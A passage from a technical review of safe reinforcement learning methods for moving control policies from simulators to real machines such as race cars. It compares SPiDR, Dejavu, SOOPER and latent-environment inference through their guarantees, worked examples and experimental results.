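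The later trials also carry some risk, because each lower weight requires a new policy whose real cost is unknown until it runs. Stopping when the measured cost is close to the budget is too optimistic, since an estimate exactly on the budget is about as likely to be too low as too high. In the earlier example with five runs and a standard deviation of 10, the engineer should stop lowering λ when the average reaches 15.5, not 25. Stopping there would give up some of the reward that the later trials are meant to recover.

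The car's results don't show how much room for error there was in choosing the weight. The largest positive weight is only 1.4 times the smallest, and the team tested nothing between 0, which was unsafe, and 45, which was safe. If the boundary is at 10, a first guess could be wrong by a factor of four and still be safe, which would make the reply convincing for this car, but the boundary could also be at 44, in which case the team was lucky to choose 45.

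A claim about first contact depends on the result at the first weight the team tried, before they had seen any real costs. In a stronger experiment, researchers would write down λ in advance, train several policies and report every run. The closest other hardware trials don't fill this gap, because their methods keep learning from the real car. Wendl and colleagues also add disagreement to the cost on a race car, while Vignola and colleagues apply the limit to every model separately. Both teams share members with SPiDR's, so a trial by an unconnected laboratory would be especially useful.

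## Adding data from the real system before and after deployment

If every simulator omits the same tyre forces, runs of the real car can reveal the error, but comparing the simulators will not. Three methods from 2026 use real data to test a new policy before it takes control, limit the risk while a policy learns, and work out which simulator the real system resembles.

### Testing a new policy on an old policy's runs

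Tangri and Calliess consider a machine that already runs under a safe policy, the baseline. An engineer has trained a replacement policy, the candidate, in a simulator. Running the candidate on the machine to measure its cost would risk the harm the engineer wants to avoid, so Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, estimates that cost from the baseline's runs.

It gives more weight to runs in which the baseline happened to act as the candidate would. With π for the baseline and π′ for the candidate, the weight of one step is

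ρ(s, a) = π′(a | s) / π(a | s),

and the weight of a run up to step t is the product ρ_{0:t} = ρ(s_0, a_0) × … × ρ(s_t, a_t). Averaged over the baseline's real runs, the sum

Σ γ^t ρ_{0:t} c_t

equals the candidate's true cost return. This works because the probability of a run is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the policy, and next-state probabilities, which depend on the real system. The next-state probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio and nobody has to know them. They cancel even if the next state depends on something hidden, such as battery voltage, which the proof for the surrogate cost does not allow.

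The three-state example shows the calculation. Take a model error of 0.05 and a slightly looser budget of 5.2. The baseline chooses action A in 20 per cent of runs and B in 80 per cent, which gives a true cost return of 5.04. The candidate reverses these shares. Its cost return is 4.86 in every simulator but 5.31 in reality, so it looks safe and is not. A typical set of 1,000 baseline runs would look like this:

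| First action | Runs | Runs that reach the costly state | Weight | Weighted cost (9 per costly run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 120 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 4,320 |
| B | 800 | 440 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 990 |

The total is 5,310, or 5.31 per run, which is the candidate's true cost return.

The baseline has to choose its actions partly at random, because if it always chose B, its runs would contain no information about A. The two policies also have to be similar, because the weights multiply over the steps of a run. If the candidate were 10 per cent more likely than the baseline to take each action in a 100-step run, the run's weight would be about 13,800 and it would dominate the average. Dejavu therefore caps the cumulative weight at a value ρ_max, and its training penalises the candidate for moving away from the baseline.

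### The decision rule

Let X be the weighted cost of one run over H steps, with the cap applied. From n runs, Dejavu calculates an upper confidence bound U_n on the average of X, and it deploys the candidate if

U_n + γ^H c_max / (1 − γ) ≤ d.

The second term allows for costs after the recording stops. It is only 0.004 for runs of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1.

The bound comes from an imaginary series of bets. Dividing each X by its largest possible value gives a number Y between 0 and 1, and m is the limit on X on the same scale. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the candidate's average Y is below m. Each run multiplies the capital by 1 + b(m − Y), where the gambler sets the stake b before seeing the run. If the candidate is unsafe, these bets lose on average, and by Ville's inequality the capital has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. Dejavu deploys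 the candidate once the capital reaches that level, which is also when U_n first satisfies the rule.

Because the theorem covers the whole series of bets, the engineer can check the result after every batch of runs and stop as soon as the candidate passes. With an ordinary confidence interval, each extra check would increase the chance of approving an unsafe policy.

### One failure allowance for an unlimited series of tests

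An engineer who keeps improving a policy will run many tests, and if each had the same chance of error, at least one error would eventually become almost certain. Tangri and Calliess instead divide a total error probability of 0.075 among the tests, giving 1/2 of it to the first, 1/6 to the second, 1/12 to the third, 1/20 to the fourth and so on. These shares never add up to more than 0.075, however many tests are run. A further 0.025 covers the possibility that the first policy was unsafe, so the probability that any deployed policy breaks the limit is at most 0.10.

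The tests would become stricter and stricter under this scheme, so Dejavu passes the allowance of a successful test on to the next one. This is valid because the guarantee concerns whether an unsafe policy is ever deployed. If the policy that passed was safe, its test used none of the allowance, and if it was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed in that sequence of events. The first test has an allowance of 0.01875, which is half of the first share. The other half is reserved for later candidates in case the first one fails. If the first one passes, the second test has an allowance of 0.027. If every candidate passes, the allowance approaches 0.048 instead of zero.

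Dejavu also reuses the same runs to test each new candidate until it approves one. The approved policy then becomes the baseline, and the collection of runs starts again.

### How much data a test needs

The experiments used a cap of about 2.72. With γ = 0.99 and runs of 1,000 steps, X could be as high as 272, so a cost limit of 5 is only 0.018 on the gambler's scale. Dejavu also limits the stake, and a single run can raise the capital by at most 0.9 per cent. The first test requires a capital of 53, which takes at least 427 runs to reach, even if none of them incurs any cost.

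Candidates close to the limit need far more runs. By Tangri and Calliess's formula, a candidate with an expected cost of 2.5 needs at least 850 runs on average, and one with an expected cost of 4 needs more than 2,100. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so a much stricter allowance, with α reduced from 0.0375 to 0.0007, only slightly more than doubles it.

The test is valid even if the simulator is poor. But a poor simulator produces candidates with a smaller real margin below the limit, or none, so the engineer needs more real data to get one approved.

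### What the test assumes

Dejavu needs a safe policy to start from. The engineer must not use the test runs to train or select the candidate, and the runs must be independent, with the same distribution of starting states and the same dynamics throughout. If a tyre wears down after the test, the approval no longer applies. Tangri and Calliess list changing dynamics and machines that run continuously without resets as open problems.

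The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that no cumulative weight exceeds the cap. If one does, capping it lowers the estimated cost, which can make an unsafe policy look safe. In the three-state example, a cap of 2.72 cuts the weight of A from 4 to 2.72 and the estimate from 5.31 to 3.93, so the unsafe candidate would pass with enough data.

The average capped weight, which they call the retained mass, provides a check. It equals 1 if the cap never takes effect, and it is 0.74 in this example. In their experiments it averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 on the three tasks, so the assumption failed on all of them. They prove that the resulting error is at most

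c_max Σ γ^t (1 − retained mass at step t).

If the retained mass were 0.80 at every step of the first task, the estimate could be too low by up to 20, four times the cost limit. The real error was probably much smaller, since the formula assigns the maximum cost to everything above the cap. But the theorem does not cover these experiments as they were run, and the evidence that the deployed policies were safe is their measured cost.

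### Dejavu and SPiDR on three tasks

Tangri and Calliess compared four methods with 20 random seeds each. A second simulator played the part of the real system.

| | HalfCheetahVelocity | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1 per step for | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | Being in a hazard zone or by a wall | Standing on an icy tile |
| Cost limit | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Main differences on the test system | Stronger motors, less damping | The same, plus a one-step motor delay | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% |
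| Average test-system steps used by Dejavu | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |
| SPiDR's λ: first estimate | 7 | 0.66 | 120 |
| SPiDR's λ: final choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 |

Dejavu met its lifetime guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR. CPO, which learned directly on the test system, earned the most reward but often broke the limit. CPO restricts only the size of the violation at each update, so in theory all its policies could be unsafe. HCPI, a 2015 method that also tests candidates on the baseline's runs, was safe but hardly improved on its starting policy.

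SPiDR's safety here is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tangri and Calliess used the test system to choose the penalty weight λ. They tried four or five weights per task and ran each on three versions of the test system. Among the weights with the fewest violations, they kept the one with the highest reward. The first estimates came from As and colleagues' rule of making the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. On IcyLake, that estimate was 120, which made the limit impossible for any policy to meet. A first estimate made from simulation alone can therefore be far too cautious to work.

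SPiDR's lower reward does not show that Dejavu is the better method either. Apart from the tuning, SPiDR used no data from the test system, while Dejavu used millions of steps of it on two of the tasks. At the race car's 60 steps per second, 9.57 million steps would take 44 hours of driving. On those two tasks, the settings also tied each new policy to the previous one twice as strongly for SPiDR as for Dejavu, which may have slowed SPiDR's improvement.

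### Guaranteeing a procedure and testing a policy

The theorem by As and colleagues applies to each policy that meets the budget on the surrogate cost, so Tangri and Calliess's objection that SPiDR's guarantee covers the training procedure and not the individual policy is a little too strong if taken literally. But the theorem assumes that the penalty covers the real model error, and nothing in the training checks that. Suppose two engineers use the same simulators, but one has a car with new tyres and the other has a car with worn ones. SPiDR gives them the same policy with the same guarantee, even if only the first car is safe. Dejavu can give them different answers because their cars produce different runs.

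Dejavu's figure of 10 per cent also describes how often repeated use of the method would lead to an unsafe deployment, not how likely a particular approved policy is to be unsafe. Suppose 1,000 engineers had simulators so poor that all their first candidates were unsafe. With an allowance of 0.01875, up to about 19 of these candidates would pass, and every approved policy would be unsafe.

Tangri and Calliess point out that the two methods can work together, with SPiDR training the candidates and Dejavu testing them. They did not try this, and their candidates were trained in a single simulator without a penalty. The combination could save a lot of real data, because a candidate with a larger margin below the limit passes the test sooner. However, the penalty might push the candidate further from the baseline, which would make the weights more variable and the test slower.

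### Learning with a safe policy in reserve

SOOPER, from Wendl and colleagues, lets a policy act on the real system while it is still being trained. A cautious policy takes over when the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future cost reaches the budget. In their simulated transfer experiments, SPiDR supplied the cautious policy. This is easier than using SPiDR to produce the final policy, because the cautious policy has to be safe but can be slow, and SOOPER then learns a better one.

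Once the cautious policy takes over, it keeps control until the end of the run. The forecast is the expected cost of following that policy from then on, so it would not apply if the new policy regained control. The safety proof shows, step by step, that while the new policy is in control, handing over at the next step would still keep the expected cost within the limit.

The new policy trains in simulation, using an ensemble of neural networks fitted to the real runs. A simulated run ends where the cautious policy would take over, and the program adds a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would still earn. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a handover when it can earn more by continuing. The handover rule enforces the cost limit, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do the training. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, costs stayed high on the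 cart-pole and race car tasks. With the early endings in place, handovers became less frequent as training went on.

SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting states where the ensemble is uncertain. The resulting data make the forecast less pessimistic, which gives the new policy more room. A second theorem limits the reward lost during N episodes, compared with the best safe policy, to a multiple of

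Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, so caution costs reward mainly at the beginning.

Both theorems assume that the true dynamics lie within the model's stated margin of error. They also assume that the cautious policy's future cost, from any state, is no higher than that of the best safe policy. SPiDR does not ensure the second condition, because it limits the expected cost only from the usual starting points, not from states that a less cautious policy might drive the car into.

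Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the cautious policy had trained on the wrong dynamics. It stayed within the limit throughout on all five, and none of the rival methods that also stayed within it did clearly better. It remained safe when they added random noise of up to 0.25 to control signals that range from −1 to 1. On PointGoal2, it reached the best achievable performance from each of three starting policies with different degrees of caution. An engineer who plans to use SOOPER afterwards can therefore choose a large weight λ and recover the lost reward.

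On a real race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy over five repetitions and kept the measured cost within the limit throughout. The starting policy was trained in a physics-based simulator, but Wendl and colleagues do not say that it was trained with SPiDR, so the trial is not direct evidence for using SPiDR as a fallback. In a second trial, the starting policy was trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved it without exceeding the cost limit.

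SOOPER learns a model that can generalise from one run to similar situations, so it needs less data. Dejavu uses no model, so it needs more runs, but model errors cannot invalidate its test.

### Inferring which simulator is closest to reality

A policy that has to be safe on both dry and icy tracks will drive slowly on a dry one. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings*, let the policy find out which kind of track it is on. An encoder network turns recorded steps into z, a short list of numbers that describes the environment. These numbers serve the same purpose as values for mass or friction, though they are not those values. The policy receives z as an additional input and, by training across many simulators, learns to act differently for different values of z.

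With little data the estimate of z is poor, and the policy may act as if it were in the wrong environment. Han and Feng bound the expected cost by

d + L_c ε(N),

where ε(N) is the expected distance between the estimated and the correct z after N recorded steps, and L_c is the steepest rate at which the cost return changes with z. With a budget of 10 and L_c = 4, an error of 0.5 allows a cost return of up to 12. Once more data reduce the error to 0.1, the bound is 10.4.

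To offset the excess, the policy starts cautiously. The program predicts a distribution of future costs and evaluates each action by the average of the highest ones, such as the worst half. If that average is over the limit, the program adjusts the action. As data arrive, it includes more of the lower costs in the average, and the policy becomes less cautious. The expected cost stays within the budget as long as this caution lowers it by at least L_c ε(N).

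The proof assumes that the real system lies within the range of the training simulators, so the method does not correct errors that all the simulators share. If every simulator omits tyre forces, no value of z can represent them. The values of L_c, ε(N) and the saving from caution also come from simulation. Han and Feng use medians for these, so about half of the simulated environments had larger estimation errors than the one they plan for. In their final theorem, they prove that a safe level of caution exists after enough data, but not that the first steps on the real system are safe.

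The tests used PointGoal2 and a driving task in which one automated car smooths the flow of traffic behind it. In the driving task, the cost rises as the time to a collision with the car in front or behind gets shorter. The table shows averages in the test simulators.

| Method | PointGoal2 reward | PointGoal2 cost (limit 10) | Driving reward | Driving cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred z with adjustable caution | 49.6 | 8.9 | 364.9 | 16.8 |
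| Inferred z without the caution | 54.2 | 10.1 | – | – |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 279.9 | 18.5 |
| Domain randomisation | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405.3 | 21.6 |
| One training simulator | 91.4 | 29.6 | 284.4 | 31.0 |

SPiDR went over the cost limit on PointGoal2, where As and colleagues had found it safe. The gap between the simulator and the real system was much wider this time, with the robot's mass up to twice its standard value instead of 5 per cent above it. A larger λ would probably have lowered both the cost and the reward. The cost exceeded the limit by less than the reported spread of 1.65. On the driving task, the rewards vary by 160 or more either way, so the ranking by reward means little.

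Some test environments used parameter values outside the training range, and the new method's average cost stayed below the limit there too. But the same parameters varied in training and testing, so the experiment did not test the method on an effect missing from every training simulator.

### What an engineer must already have

| Method | Needed in advance | Data from the true system | Response to an error that all simulators share |
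|---|---|---|---|
| SPiDR | Simulator family and a large enough λ | None, unless used to tune λ | Safe only if λ happens to cover it |
| Dejavu | Safe policy that acts partly at random | Hundreds or thousands of its runs per test | Appears in the estimated cost |
| SOOPER | Safe fallback and a model with a correct margin of error | Runs collected while learning | The model can learn it from the runs |
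| Inferred z | Simulator family that includes the true system | Steps recorded after deployment | No value of z represents it |

For a new machine, the safe starting policy is the hardest thing to obtain. On two of their tasks, Tangri and Calliess obtained one by training with a much lower budget, such as 0.5 instead of 5. They chose that budget after trial runs under the most adverse test conditions, then confirmed the policy's safety with 256 more runs on the test system. On a real machine, those runs would be the first contact with the system, so they would already have to be safe. Even if every run had a cost of zero, their method would need more than 140 runs to confirm that the policy meets a limit of 5 with an allowance of 0.025. Somebody still has to judge from simulation alone whether the first of those runs is acceptable.
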